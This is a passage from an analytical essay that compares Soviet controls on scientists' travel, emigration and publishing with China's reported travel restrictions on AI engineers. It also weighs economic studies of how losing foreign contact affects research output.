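Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biochemist, documented around 1970 how Soviet citizens applied to travel abroad, and The New York Review of Books summarised his account. An applicant filled in questionnaires about his whole life and his extended family, and enclosed his marriage certificate and his children's birth certificates. His superiors at work, the local Communist Party bureau and the district bureau all had to endorse a reference on his "political maturity and moral stability". The papers then went to a department of the Party's Central Committee, and finally to its Exit Commission, which checked the applicant's record. The commission reviewed almost 96,000 applications in 1957.

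Da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov found that the Soviet approval procedure in the late 1940s was so slow that scientists almost always missed the conference deadline before an answer came. Officials therefore often did not need to refuse. Later the state allowed more travel but kept it in groups. Igor Orlov (2023), in *Особенности научного туризма в СССР* ("Features of scientific tourism in the USSR"), writes that even scientists going to a congress had to arrange the trip through the state travel agency, Intourist. About 8,500 people travelled as "scientific tourists" in 1960.

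A small mistake abroad could stop a Soviet scientist from travelling for years. In an interview published by Centropa, an oral history archive, one scientist recalled a conference in Germany where colleagues elected him chairman of a working group. He needed the Central Committee's permission to accept but could not admit this to the foreigners, so he pretended not to want the post. His interpreter, a KGB informer, reported that he had refused "indistinctly". He could not go abroad again for six or seven years.

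Soviet officials considered what applicants knew. When the chemist Alexander Nesmeyanov was a candidate for an international post in 1946, the commissar for the chemical industry vouched that he did not work on military chemistry or know its production secrets. But officials refused many people permission to travel for other reasons, including two winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

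Sergei Novikov won the Fields Medal in 1970, but the Soviet authorities did not let him go to Nice to collect it. A note in *Interview with Sergey P. Novikov* (Buchstaber, 2003) explains that they were punishing him for letters in support of people they had arrested and sent to mental hospitals. Grigory Margulis won the medal in 1978, and the authorities did not let him go to Helsinki to receive it. The Abel Prize's *A biography of Gregory Margulis* (2021) gives no reason for the refusal, though it describes earlier discrimination against him as a Jew. He first travelled abroad in 1979.

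Neither refusal protected a secret, because both men had won their prizes for published theorems. The mathematician Jacques Tits presented Margulis's work in Helsinki when Margulis could not attend. Once officials can refuse any trip, they can use that power to punish dissent or exclude a disfavoured group. Nothing published shows that China has used the AI travel list this way, but such use would be hard to detect because the criteria are unpublished.

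Nobody could leave the Soviet Union without permission, whereas most Chinese citizens can get a passport and leave. Mainland residents crossed the border about 290 million times in 2024, counting both directions and trips to Hong Kong and Macau. The Los Angeles Times' *Relaxed Soviet Emigration Policy Proves Easier Said Than Done, Travelers Find* (1991) gave a forecast of only about 4 million short-term Soviet trips that year, even after several years of liberalisation.

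All Soviet scientists had to apply to travel abroad, so officials did not need to know which ones mattered. Chinese officials first have to identify the people they want to restrict. This may be difficult in AI because, as Bloomberg noted in September, much of the country's elite talent emerged only after ChatGPT came out in 2022, mostly at private companies. A young researcher who has just worked out how to stabilise a large training run might leave the country before anyone in government has heard of her.

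The Soviet control was stronger overall because it also stopped people officials had not listed. Once officials have identified someone, the Chinese system is at least as strong. If they impose a formal exit ban, border computers can apply it at every airport within minutes, and biometric checks make using a false passport risky. The reported travel approvals seem to lack this enforcement at the border unless a ban accompanies them.

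### Families and emigration

Soviet officials commonly let a scientist visit the West only if close relatives stayed at home. The reported Chinese rule for the spouses and children of some executives could work the same way. According to the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, older Chinese restrictions on nuclear scientists, leading university researchers and heads of state companies sometimes affected their families too. The Soviet rules covered more people, since every relative needed permission to travel, but there may be little difference for a family that Chinese officials have named.

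The two states differ more in how they treat people who want to leave for good. From the early 1970s many Soviet Jews applied to emigrate to Israel, and more than 150,000 did so during the decade. The Soviet government refused to let many scientists go because they were too valuable, then dismissed them and prosecuted them for being unemployed, according to the Committee of Concerned Scientists, an American group founded to help them. People in this position became known as *refuseniks*.

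A Soviet scientist who applied to emigrate could lose his job the same day. Chemistry World's *Scientists who applied to emigrate from the Soviet Union* describes refuseniks who also lost access to laboratories, computers and specialist libraries, and could no longer publish or attend conferences, even within the country. In JTA's *3 Jewish Scientists Appeal to Tel Aviv U President* (1972), three refuseniks complained that the state was treating them like "a material possession upon which an embargo can be imposed".

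Dismissing scientists who applied to emigrate discouraged others from applying, but it wasted the expertise the Soviet state wanted to keep. A chemist without a laboratory could not do his research, and his skills faded. Some refuseniks also became well-known critics of the government. No report describes a Chinese AI company dismissing an engineer for asking to travel, and a company would have little reason to do so, since it needs her work. The Chinese system is less effective than the Soviet one was at stopping emigration, but it gets more work out of the people who stay.

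The Soviet Union often cited secrecy when it refused exit visas, and before 1991 these refusals had no reliable time limit. Vladimir Slepak, a radio engineer who had worked on air defence, applied to emigrate in 1970 and was not allowed to leave until 1987, by which time what he knew about radar must have been badly out of date.

On 20 May 1991, the Soviet legislature finally limited passport refusals on secrecy grounds, passing a law on entry and exit by 320 votes to 37. Los Angeles Times' *Emigration Law Passed by Soviets* (1991) reports that officials could refuse a passport on these grounds only to someone who had seen classified information within the past five years. The law also gave refuseniks a right of appeal and abolished exit visas, with full effect from January 1993. Some deputies feared a brain drain. One of them, a taxi driver from Ukraine, warned, "The weak won't leave, only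 the strong will."

Three days later, a campaigner told the newspaper that officials could extend the five-year limit indefinitely. The Soviet Union broke up before the law was fully in force, and Russia wrote its own law.

| Rule | How long secret knowledge could keep someone in | Extension |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet practice before 1991 | No reliable limit | Not needed |
| Soviet law of 1991 | Five years after last access | Possible without limit |
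| Russian law of 1996 | Five years after last access | Up to ten years in total |
| Chinese cooling-off period, core staff | Two to three years after leaving the post, by Xie's figures | Unclear |
| Reported Chinese list of AI staff | No published limit | Unclear |

On paper, China's rule for people who have left secret posts is milder than both the Soviet law and the Russian one. The reported AI list is closer to Soviet practice before 1991, because nobody outside the government knows when a name comes off it.

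Secrecy refusals also outlasted the Soviet state. Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group, published an account by people who helped applicants appeal. According to that account, a senior official told the appeal commission in February 1994 that Russia had about 6,000 secrecy refuseniks, of whom only 180 had reapplied to emigrate. The others wanted to travel and return. Most applicants who appealed won, despite opposition from the military. In China, the State Council department that imposed an exit ban also reviews it, so an engineer there would probably have less chance of winning an appeal.

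An appeal commission may not help if the security service can ignore it. JTA's *Post-Communist Russia Denies Some Jews Permission to Leave* reports a lawyer's complaint that Russia's security service, the FSB, still had the final word. A man named Masarsky had worked at a submarine plant, and the information he knew became public after he left the plant. The FSB insisted that it had been improperly declassified, and he still could not join his family abroad. An AI engineer whose company has published her model could face a similar argument.

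### Letters, copies and networks

Before a Soviet scientist could publish a paper, a commission at his institute had to certify that it contained no secrets, and then the state censor, Glavlit, checked it again. The USSR Council of Ministers' *List of Information Comprising State Secrets* (1947), which gave the broadest categories of secrets, appeared in the newspaper *Izvestiia*, but the detailed lists that censors used were secret. Each important institute had a "first department", an office linked to the KGB that kept the institute's classified documents.

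Even routine copying was difficult in the Soviet Union. Until 1989 institutes kept photocopiers in locked rooms and logged what staff copied. Dissidents retyped banned books with carbon paper, a few copies at a time. Censors read foreign mail and removed pages from Western journals before scientists saw them. Medvedev described these controls in two books that circulated unofficially, and in May 1970 the authorities forcibly placed him in a psychiatric hospital, according to the Iofe Center's *Medvedev Zhores Alexandrovich*.

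The KGB learned what scientists thought mostly from other people. Its file on the theoretical physicist Lev Landau, published in the Bukovsky Archive's *Landau on Hungary and Bolshevik fascism* (2017), includes informers' reports of private conversations. In 1948 Landau told an agent about an American scientist who wanted to move to the Soviet Union: "What a fool! I wish I could change places with him." He nevertheless did calculations for the Soviet nuclear weapons programme, which looked like loyalty, but he did them out of fear and stopped when Stalin died.

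China can watch far more people than the Soviet Union could, with far fewer informers. Its internet companies must know their users' identities and help investigators, and its police can search phone records, payments and train tickets. An employer can log every file an engineer opens. The KGB had nothing comparable, and the Chinese system is better at finding out who talks to whom.

China's controls are weaker at stopping research content from leaving the country. Its internet filters mainly block what comes in. They have blocked Hugging Face since 2023, for example, yet Chinese labs publish their models there, and researchers commonly use virtual private networks to get around the filters. The government could tighten the filters, but that would cut its own labs off from foreign code.

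Monitoring can protect large files better than short descriptions of know-how. Sending a two-terabyte model over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes about 44 hours, which a competent security team should notice. A page explaining a training method takes up a few kilobytes and, once encrypted, looks like any other short message. An engineer who fears that her work computer is monitored can type it on a friend's phone. To get the same page abroad, a Soviet engineer needed a traveller, a foreign contact in Moscow or a letter that the censors would not open.

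Computers help Chinese officials track engineers, but they also make the engineers' know-how easier to steal from a distance. The CIA generally needed a person in the building to copy a Soviet design from a locked safe, whereas a hacker abroad can copy a Chinese lab's digital files without one.

Soviet censors could suppress an important idea only if they recognised it, a weakness that more surveillance would not have fixed. In 1962 the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a book with a method for calculating how radio waves scatter off the edges of objects. The censors evidently saw no military value in it. The US Air Force translated the book in 1971, and engineers at Lockheed used the method to design an aircraft that radar could hardly detect. Reviewers of AI research could face the same problem, because the importance of a method may not be clear until someone tries it on a much larger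 model.

The Soviet state also shared know-how on purpose. In 1956 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of its nuclear weapons project, travelled to Britain with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and lectured on secret fusion research at Britain's main nuclear centre. Da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov explain that nuclear physicists were among the first to regain foreign contact because the bomb had given them influence with the country's leaders. People on the Chinese list, by contrast, are reportedly kept in the country because of their importance.

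Kurchatov needed the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, to declassify that work. DeepSeek decides for itself what to publish, and the interim rules only require it to register some releases.

### One employer and many

The Soviet state employed almost every scientist and could decide where each one worked. It put its most sensitive weapons laboratories in fenced, closed cities, such as Arzamas-16, which ordinary maps did not show. In the early years, residents could not leave even for a holiday without special permission. The state also relied on privileges to keep them there, giving them better flats and better-stocked shops than most Soviet citizens had.

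A Soviet physicist at Arzamas-16 who fell out with the authorities could not resign to join a competitor, because there was none, and refusing all work was an offence. Staff at each laboratory also knew only part of the programme, so few people could reveal all of it.

Soviet controls on work and residence were much stronger than China's. Chinese AI companies compete for the same engineers. When Luo Fuli moved from DeepSeek to Xiaomi, she stayed in China but took what she knew to another company. Each such move increases the number of people who know a method and the number of computers that store it. The Chinese state could tell companies to stop hiring from each other, or put leading researchers in a closed laboratory, but no public evidence shows that it has done either.

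Soviet controls were also much worse for the people who lived under them. A well-paid engineer in Hangzhou who can change employers, buy a flat and holiday in Yunnan has less to resent than a Soviet scientist whom the state assigned to a town behind barbed wire. If insiders leak out of resentment, competition between companies may make each insider less likely to leak while increasing the number of people who could.

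Personal connections abroad also weaken China's controls, a problem the Soviet Union mostly did not have. Many Chinese AI researchers who work abroad have former classmates at Chinese labs and can discuss work with them in Chinese. Soviet scientists had few such colleagues in the West until the emigration of the 1970s. The diaspora also brings know-how into China, so officials have good reason to let these conversations continue.

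When Soviet physicists wanted to join their international union in 1956, Vladimir Kirillin, head of the Central Committee's science department, supported them partly because foreign contact created "opportunities for obtaining broad information about achievements of foreign science". China depends more on foreign science and technology than the Soviet Union did. Its AI labs write most of their training code with software that began at American companies, and their engineers read foreign papers within hours of publication. The Soviet weapons programme could work for years from a few good intelligence reports, but an AI lab that stopped reading foreign papers for six months would fall behind.

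### What Soviet secrecy achieved

Soviet secrecy hid a major nuclear accident and a nuclear launch system from the public for years. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded near the closed city of Chelyabinsk-40 and contaminated a wide area. The Western public first heard about it in 1976 from Medvedev, who by then lived in London, and the Soviet government admitted it only in 1989. A partly automated system for launching nuclear missiles after an attack went into service in 1985 and became publicly known in 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

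The clearest case for secrecy is Biopreparat, a network of institutes that developed biological weapons behind a civilian front. It started in the early 1970s and grew to about 30,000 staff. Western governments had suspicions, especially after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they did not understand its scale until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, contacted the British during an approved business trip to Paris. The questionnaires and references used to screen travelers had not identified him as a risk.

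Travel rules did not stop Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Moscow institute that designed radars for fighter aircraft. From 1979 to 1985 he gave the CIA thousands of pages of documents without leaving the country. At first he took them home at lunchtime and photographed them. One of his motives was that Stalin's government had executed his wife's mother and sent her father to a labour camp, so coercion that was supposed to prevent leaks helped to cause one forty years later.

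These stories are a biased sample. Historians can count only the secrets that came out, so any list of Soviet secrets makes the system look leakier than it was. But spy agencies usually keep quiet about the secrets they obtain, which has the opposite effect. Soviet officials did not know about Tolkachev's spying for six years, and during that time they would have counted the radar secrets he passed on as safe.

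Biopreparat still gives a rough idea of how rarely people leak under strict secrecy. Suppose 100 people knew enough to describe the whole programme, and Pasechnik was the first to do so, after 15 years. That is one leak in 1,500 person-years, or about a 0.07 percent chance per person each year. If the 200 people who know an AI method were equally discreet, the chance of a leak in a given year would be about 12 percent, compared with 63 percent in the earlier example. The 100 is a guess and a single leak is very little data, so the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

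### Bombs and language models

A rival can work out a secret without a leak. The United States tested the first hydrogen bomb in 1952. The Soviet Union tested a bomb of the same basic design in 1955, followed by Britain in 1957, China in 1967 and France in 1968. Producing the materials took some of that time, and spies may have supplied hints. Still, a government that kept the design secret could expect to gain years.

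Da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov write that by the mid-1950s it was obvious that US classification of everything about atomic energy had not stopped the Soviet Union from building nuclear weapons. President Eisenhower moved towards sharing civilian nuclear technology while keeping the weapons secret. His policy depended on the two being separable, which the historians doubt. China relies on a similar separation when it lets companies publish their models but keeps their engineers in the country.

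If competitors would independently find a Chinese lab's AI method in six months on average, the method would stay exclusive for about 4.0 months with one leak a year. With secrecy as tight as that of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, it would stay exclusive for about 5.6 months, less than two months longer.

Weapons and commercial AI differ in other ways that matter here:

- A bomb does its job in storage, but an AI company has to sell its product, and each customer can study the answers.
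- A weapons designer needs uranium or plutonium, which governments can guard. A foreign AI lab that learns a Chinese method probably has the chips already.
- A bomb design can stay useful for decades, far longer than most training methods.

Chip manufacturing is closer to the Soviet case than AI research is, because production know-how takes much longer to rediscover. The Soviet record is therefore probably a better guide to the chip executives on China's list than to the AI researchers.

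### Whether today's tools work better

The best argument that China's controls can work as well as the Soviet ones is that they can cover far fewer people. The Soviet Union restricted its whole population for decades to keep almost everything secret. China may need to watch only a few hundred people, each for as long as their work is ahead of competitors'. Computers make this monitoring easier, and the rest of China's 1.4 billion people can travel and trade as usual. The few hundred keep interesting jobs and high salaries, so fewer of them should turn to spying, as the Soviet engineer Adolf Tolkachev did. Tolkachev went unnoticed for years, but if an engineer copies a model, security staff may find it in the logs the same day. On this view, a selective system could match the Soviet results with far fewer restrictions.

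The best argument against the comparison is that the Soviet controls worked because they closed every route for passing on knowledge at once. A physicist who could not travel also could not phone a foreign colleague freely, photocopy a report, change employers or publish without a censor's approval. Under the travel rule alone, he could have given away a great deal without leaving Moscow. China has restricted some engineers' travel but left most of the other routes open, and it cannot close them without damaging the companies whose know-how it wants to protect.

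The second argument is more convincing for AI methods. China is better than the Soviet Union was at stopping a named person at the border and at tracing a large file. It is probably worse at keeping short ideas in the country, and these make up a large part of AI labs' knowledge. Travel restrictions work better at preventing the permanent loss of experienced engineers and their tacit knowledge. For this purpose, the Chinese system may be nearly as effective as the Soviet one, provided officials put engineers on the travel-control list before they decide to leave.

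This judgement could change if the labs became more secretive. A company that stopped publishing, divided its work so that only 20 people understood a whole model, and used that model internally instead of selling it would look much more like Arzamas-16. China's digital tools would then have far less to monitor, and judging by the Soviet experience, such a secret could last for years unless a foreign competitor found it sooner.

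## What the restrictions cost research

Restricting AI engineers' travel to keep their knowledge in China also limits what they can learn from foreign colleagues. No study has yet measured how much Chinese AI research loses as a result, because the approval rule is too recent and nobody outside the government knows exactly whom it covers. The nearest evidence comes from researchers who lost foreign contact for other reasons, including a world war, a hurricane and a blocked search engine.

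### Science without foreign contact

*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) studies the most drastic case, the First World War, which divided scientists into an Allied camp and a Central camp led by Germany. Foreign journals arrived late, and organisers cancelled international conferences or invited only one side. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their German colleagues.

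The three economists collected the articles in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930. After 1914, the share of citations that went to recent research from the other camp fell by about 85 percent, relative to research from home. Citations to the other camp's prewar work did not fall disproportionately. Scientists probably did not know about the new foreign results, since refusing to cite the enemy for political reasons would have reduced citations to older papers too.

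Iaria and colleagues estimated the damage by comparing fields within a country. American biochemists had relied on leading research from the other camp, while American biologists had relied on research at home. After 1914, the biochemists' output fell by about 30 percent compared with the biologists'. The decline was at least twice as large among scientists who had depended on the top 1 percent of papers as among those who had depended on the top 3 or 5 percent. Output also fell far more among the most productive scientists than among the rest. War deaths do not seem to explain these results, which also hold when chemists, who did much of the weapons work, are excluded.

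An AI engineer in Hangzhou is much better off than a German chemist was in 1916, because she can read a foreign paper the day it appears. The loss from a travel rule alone should be much less than 30 percent. But the economists point out that the main difficulty today is finding the best research among millions of papers, and it helps to know people who can say which results are reliable. Officials reportedly choose people for the list by their importance, so they may be restricting the researchers with the most to lose.

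Communist governments also limited what people could read. In *Book Translations as Idea Flows*, Abramitzky and Sin (2014) used data on 800,000 translations and found that after communism collapsed in Eastern Europe, translations from Western languages into those of the former Communist countries increased fourfold and quickly reached Western levels. Access to foreign writing can therefore recover fast once a government stops blocking it. This finding applies poorly to travel controls, though, because Chinese AI researchers already have the texts.

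Research interests may take longer to converge. For most of the period from 1922 to 1992, Soviet and American mathematicians had little contact. Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, counted their papers by field for 1984 to 1989. Americans published about three times as many papers overall, but Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, and only 0.06 in statistics.

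Isolation was only one cause of the gaps in Soviet research. The state also spent less on computers, and statisticians risked political trouble if they handled sensitive data. Still, some gaps lasted decades. A review panel found Soviet mathematicians weak in algebraic geometry in 1961, and they were still weak in it in the 1980s.

More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated after the Soviet Union collapsed. American mathematicians who worked on similar subjects then became less productive, and the newcomers' papers roughly offset this decline. Borjas and Doran found no evidence that total output grew much. But they measured competition for a limited number of American jobs and journal pages, so their results do not show how much isolation had harmed Soviet mathematics.

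Working apart can also produce original ideas. Persi Diaconis, then at Harvard, told *The New York Times* in 1990 that the Soviet visitors had been "fantastic" because they brought something totally fresh. If Chinese labs became more isolated, they might overlook some foreign ideas but find ideas that nobody else was looking for.

*Immigration & Ideas* (Ganguli, 2012) examined whether scientists who emigrate spread ideas they have already published. It compared American citations to 1980s articles by Russian scientists who moved to the United States between 1992 and 2002 with citations to similar articles by scientists who had not moved. Citations to the older articles rose after their authors arrived. The gain was small and lasted only a few years, and it was larger in the life sciences and chemistry than in physics and mathematics. The published version, *Immigration and Ideas* (Ganguli,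 2015), also found that citations to Soviet-era work rose in American cities and fields as immigrants arrived.

Few Americans could read Russian or easily get Soviet articles, whereas Chinese AI papers are usually in English and free online, so an author's presence should matter less now. A Chinese official could cite Ganguli's result in favour of travel controls, since it suggests that people help to spread their know-how even after they publish it. But the controls hurt the researcher, because fewer foreigners notice her work and build on it.

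### A cancelled conference

In August 2012 the American Political Science Association cancelled its annual meeting in New Orleans with less than 48 hours' notice because of Hurricane Isaac. It had already published the programme, so economists knew who had been due to attend. In *Lost in the Storm*, Campos, Leon and McQuillin compared these people with participants in the association's earlier meetings and in a similar conference that went ahead.

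Their data covered 17,467 political scientists. The cancellation reduced a participant's chance of later writing a paper with another participant by 16 percent. The lost collaborations were with people at other institutions, whom a participant would be less likely to meet at work. When people from the cancelled meeting did publish together, their papers appeared in journals ranked an average of five places lower than those of people whose conference took place.

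de Leon and McQuillin (2018), in *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, used the same cancellation to measure how conferences affect citations. They followed 29,142 articles and found that presenting an article raised its chance of getting cited within four years by five percentage points.

Storms affect researchers regardless of talent, so these comparisons are more trustworthy than most. The citation result probably matters little for the people on China's list, because AI researchers usually post papers online well before a conference, and people read DeepSeek papers whether or not anyone presents them. It could matter more if officials add little-known engineers to the list.

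The loss of new partners is more relevant, although company secrecy would prevent many of these collaborations anyway. A listed researcher may also miss many more meetings than the political scientists, who missed one. Her foreign competitors can still attend and form the partnerships that she misses.

### A blocked search engine

Google closed its search site in mainland China in 2010, but many people there could still use its other services. On 1 June 2014 users suddenly lost access to all of them. Zheng and Wang (2020), in *Shadow of the great firewall*, studied how the 2014 block affected inventors who applied for American patents. They compared these inventors with others in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore who worked on similar technologies.

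The value of inventions from China fell by around 8 percent, or $57,000, relative to the comparison group. Zheng and Wang attribute this to narrower searching, because inventors in China drew less on knowledge far from their own fields. The change was greater in technologies close to science and smaller for inventors with many collaborators, who could presumably ask them for what they could not find online.

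If personal contacts make up for poor access to information, a travel rule and internet filtering could do more damage together than either does alone. This is an inference, since the study did not cover travel. AI researchers commonly get around the filters, so they may lose less than the 8 percent.

Hussinger and Palladini (2024), in *Information Accessibility and Knowledge Creation*, found a much larger effect on economists. After Google withdrew, economists in China produced about 28 percent less than those in neighbouring regions, and their citations fell by about 30 percent. Top scholars were affected most, as in the First World War. These declines seem large for the loss of a search engine when other ways of finding papers remained, and other changes in Chinese universities may explain part of them.

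### Secret patents

A travel rule doesn't stop researchers from publishing. If China also classified AI methods, or made open releases much harder, the harm to research might be more like that caused by American patent secrecy during the Second World War.

During World War II, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, about one in 25 of those filed. An inventor who received an order could not disclose the invention or obtain the patent, and had no right of appeal. On 30 November 1945 the office lifted most of the remaining orders at once. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used these records to study the firms that received orders and later inventions.

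Firms that received many secrecy orders in a field were more likely to stop patenting there, and the effect lasted through at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms and those without a government research contract. Gross thinks it is more likely that firms cut research than that they kept inventing without applying for patents, because a switch to trade secrets should have shown up mainly among large firms.

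Secrecy also delayed products. Gross searched the chemical company Du Pont's catalogues for new chemical terms from wartime patents. Terms from secret patents were almost absent from the 1944 and 1946 catalogues, but by 1949 they were about as common as terms from other patents.

Longer secrecy also meant less follow-on work. Gross compared secret patents with other patents of the same age and type. Among firms without government research contracts, he found that secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited later than those from 1940, which had stayed secret longer. The difference was clearest in citations from patents filed three or four years later and then faded, so the inventions were not permanently forgotten, but a generation of improvements seems to have been lost.

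The orders did keep secrets. New technical words from the secret patents became common in other patents and in books only from 1945.

Only part of this evidence applies to Chinese AI. The American firms lost patent rights as well as the freedom to discuss their work, whereas a Chinese lab can still sell access to a model while its engineers stay at home. The results for government contractors may be more relevant. Contractors could ask to share a secret invention with trusted people, and Gross found no measurable loss of citations to their patents. If the option to seek permission explains this result, quick approval of most trips would make China's travel rule much less harmful to research.

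Officials may not want to ease restrictions. The American agencies could lift an order early, but a 1945 account described a natural tendency to "play it safe" and leave it in place. An official who approves an engineer's trip may get the blame if the engineer leaks something or stays abroad, while one who refuses is unlikely to be blamed for an idea the engineer would have picked up at the conference.

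### Conferences and joint papers in 2025 and 2026

There appears to be no public count of how many Chinese company researchers attended the three main machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, before and after the approval rule. The large counts by the Carnegie Endowment and The Economist cover authors, most of whom do not have to attend, so DeepSeek could keep its whole core team at home and still publish at all three.

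*WIRED* found that 134 of 4,497 NeurIPS papers in 2024 had authors at both American and Chinese institutions, compared with 141 of 5,290 in 2025. The share fell from 3.0 to 2.7 percent, which could easily be chance. Researchers submitted the 2025 papers a year before Bloomberg reported the approval rule, so the count is useful mainly as a baseline.

American rules would make any later decline hard to interpret. NeurIPS added a second site in Mexico City in 2025, partly because some researchers had trouble getting visas for the main conference in San Diego. Chinese state media tend to blame the United States, as in China Daily's *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026).

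In March 2026, the organisers of NeurIPS announced that they would not accept papers from institutions on several American sanctions lists, then withdrew most of the restriction within days. By then, *WIRED* reported, the China Association for Science and Technology had said it would stop paying for scholars to attend and would not count papers from that year's conference when it evaluated researchers. A drop in Chinese participation at NeurIPS 2026 could come from that dispute, from visas or from the approval rule.

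Comparing conferences in different countries would help to separate the causes:

| Cause | At a conference in the United States | At a conference elsewhere, such as ICML 2026 in Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| American visa refusals | Both students and senior company researchers stay away | Little change |
| Chinese approval rule | Listed researchers stay away, but most students can go | Listed researchers may still stay away |

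The comparison is imperfect because officials may approve some destinations more readily than others. In early 2025 they discouraged trips to the United States and its allies, including South Korea. But the organisers know who registered and usually where they work, so they could publish totals for groups of companies without naming anyone.

### AI safety meetings

Meetings about AI safety are a special case because other countries also lose if Chinese engineers cannot attend. A lab that finds a dangerous ability in its model may describe it privately to other labs before it is ready to publish. Engineers can also explain how they tested the model and which tests gave misleading results, details that papers often leave out.

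Some exchanges continued in 2025. Researchers from American and Chinese institutions helped draw up a list of safety research priorities at a meeting in Singapore in April. In July, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series that brings together Chinese and Western scientists, met in Shanghai. Both meetings took place before the approval rule became public, and Chinese participants did not have to leave the country for the one in Shanghai.

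The Chinese participants in such dialogues have mostly been professors and heads of research institutes, so the meetings could continue much as before while the people who train the largest models stay at home. There is no public evidence that anyone has missed a safety meeting because of the 2026 rule. DeepSeek's founder declined the Paris summit more than a year before the rule became public.

Officials have reason to allow these trips, since the government says it wants AI to be secure and controllable. But an engineer who explains why a model is dangerous also reveals what it can do, and the people who approve travel may struggle to judge how much she can safely say. Holding more meetings in China would avoid the need for travel approval, although foreign labs may hesitate to send staff there.

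### Why the cost may be small

There is a good case that Chinese AI will lose very little. Its researchers read foreign papers and code online and can hold video calls. Most of DeepSeek's authors trained in China, so few of them depend on contacts from a foreign university. They also have many strong colleagues nearby. Stan reports that Peking University and Tsinghua University lead Carnegie's ranking of where elite AI researchers work. If a listed engineer cannot go to Seoul, a junior colleague can go and tell her what people discussed.

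DeepSeek made a clear technical advance with V4.1-Flash eighteen months after the first report of its travel restrictions. If the restrictions were seriously harming its research, some sign of trouble should probably have appeared by now.

DeepSeek's experience makes research losses as large as those of the First World War very unlikely, at least in the short run. It does not prove that the restrictions do no harm, because DeepSeek is one unusually capable company and nobody knows what it would have built with more foreign contact.

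The national cost depends heavily on how much the listed people contribute. Suppose again that there are 500 of them, about 1 percent of the country's AI researchers. If they account for only 1 percent of China's progress in AI, even a large loss hardly matters. If they account for 20 percent, it matters more. The table multiplies their share of progress by the fall in their output and by 365 days:

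| Listed researchers' share of progress | Delay if their output falls by 8 percent | Delay if it falls by 30 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.3 days a year | 1 day a year |
| 20 percent | 6 days a year | 22 days a year |

The 8 percent comes from the Google block and the 30 percent from the First World War, so the second column of delays is close to a worst case. Neither number is an estimate for the travel rule.

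In the earlier example, halving the number of leaks kept a method exclusive for about 24 days longer if competitors would otherwise find it in six months. China would keep that extra lead for as long as the restriction worked equally well for each new method, but these research delays could put it a little further behind every year. At 6 days a year, the total delay would exceed the extra lead after four years. At 22 days a year it would take just over one year, and at 0.3 days about eighty.

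This calculation probably overstates the long-run harm to research, because a lab that falls behind can learn from foreign papers, so the delays would not add up forever. But it also uses a generous estimate of the benefit, since a travel rule probably prevents fewer than half of all leaks. For methods that others would soon discover anyway, even modest harm to research could cancel out the benefit. The benefit is larger relative to the harm for chip production know-how.

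### Costs that would appear later

The 2026 models cannot show the full effect of the 2026 rule, because the people who built them made most of their contacts before it. Campos and colleagues looked for published collaborations over two calendar years, starting two to three years after each conference. AI researchers publish faster, but a partnership that failed to form in Seoul in July 2026 might still go unnoticed until 2027 or 2028.

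The effect on students would take longer to appear. A professor who rarely travels can introduce her doctoral students to fewer foreign researchers, so they may have fewer people to ask for advice when they run their own groups. American visa policy may affect the students' own travel at least as much as Chinese approvals do, since most students are probably not on the list.

The missing improvements Gross found were clearest after three or four years. If China ever kept important AI methods secret from its own labs as well as foreign ones, Chinese labs could miss improvements in the same way. The loss would be hard to notice, because nobody can count the papers engineers would have written had they known about a method.

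The slowest change would be Chinese and American labs drifting towards different research subjects. They already have other reasons to specialise, especially the American limits on chip exports, which give Chinese labs more reason to work on training models with less computing power. Different research subjects alone would therefore not show that travel restrictions were isolating researchers.

Researchers could look for that isolation with the measures Iaria and colleagues used. Each year, they could check whether papers from affected Chinese companies cite recent foreign work less often than papers from other Chinese groups do, and whether their titles become less similar to foreign ones. Citations would probably change first, since an engineer can stop hearing about new foreign results long before she changes what she works on.
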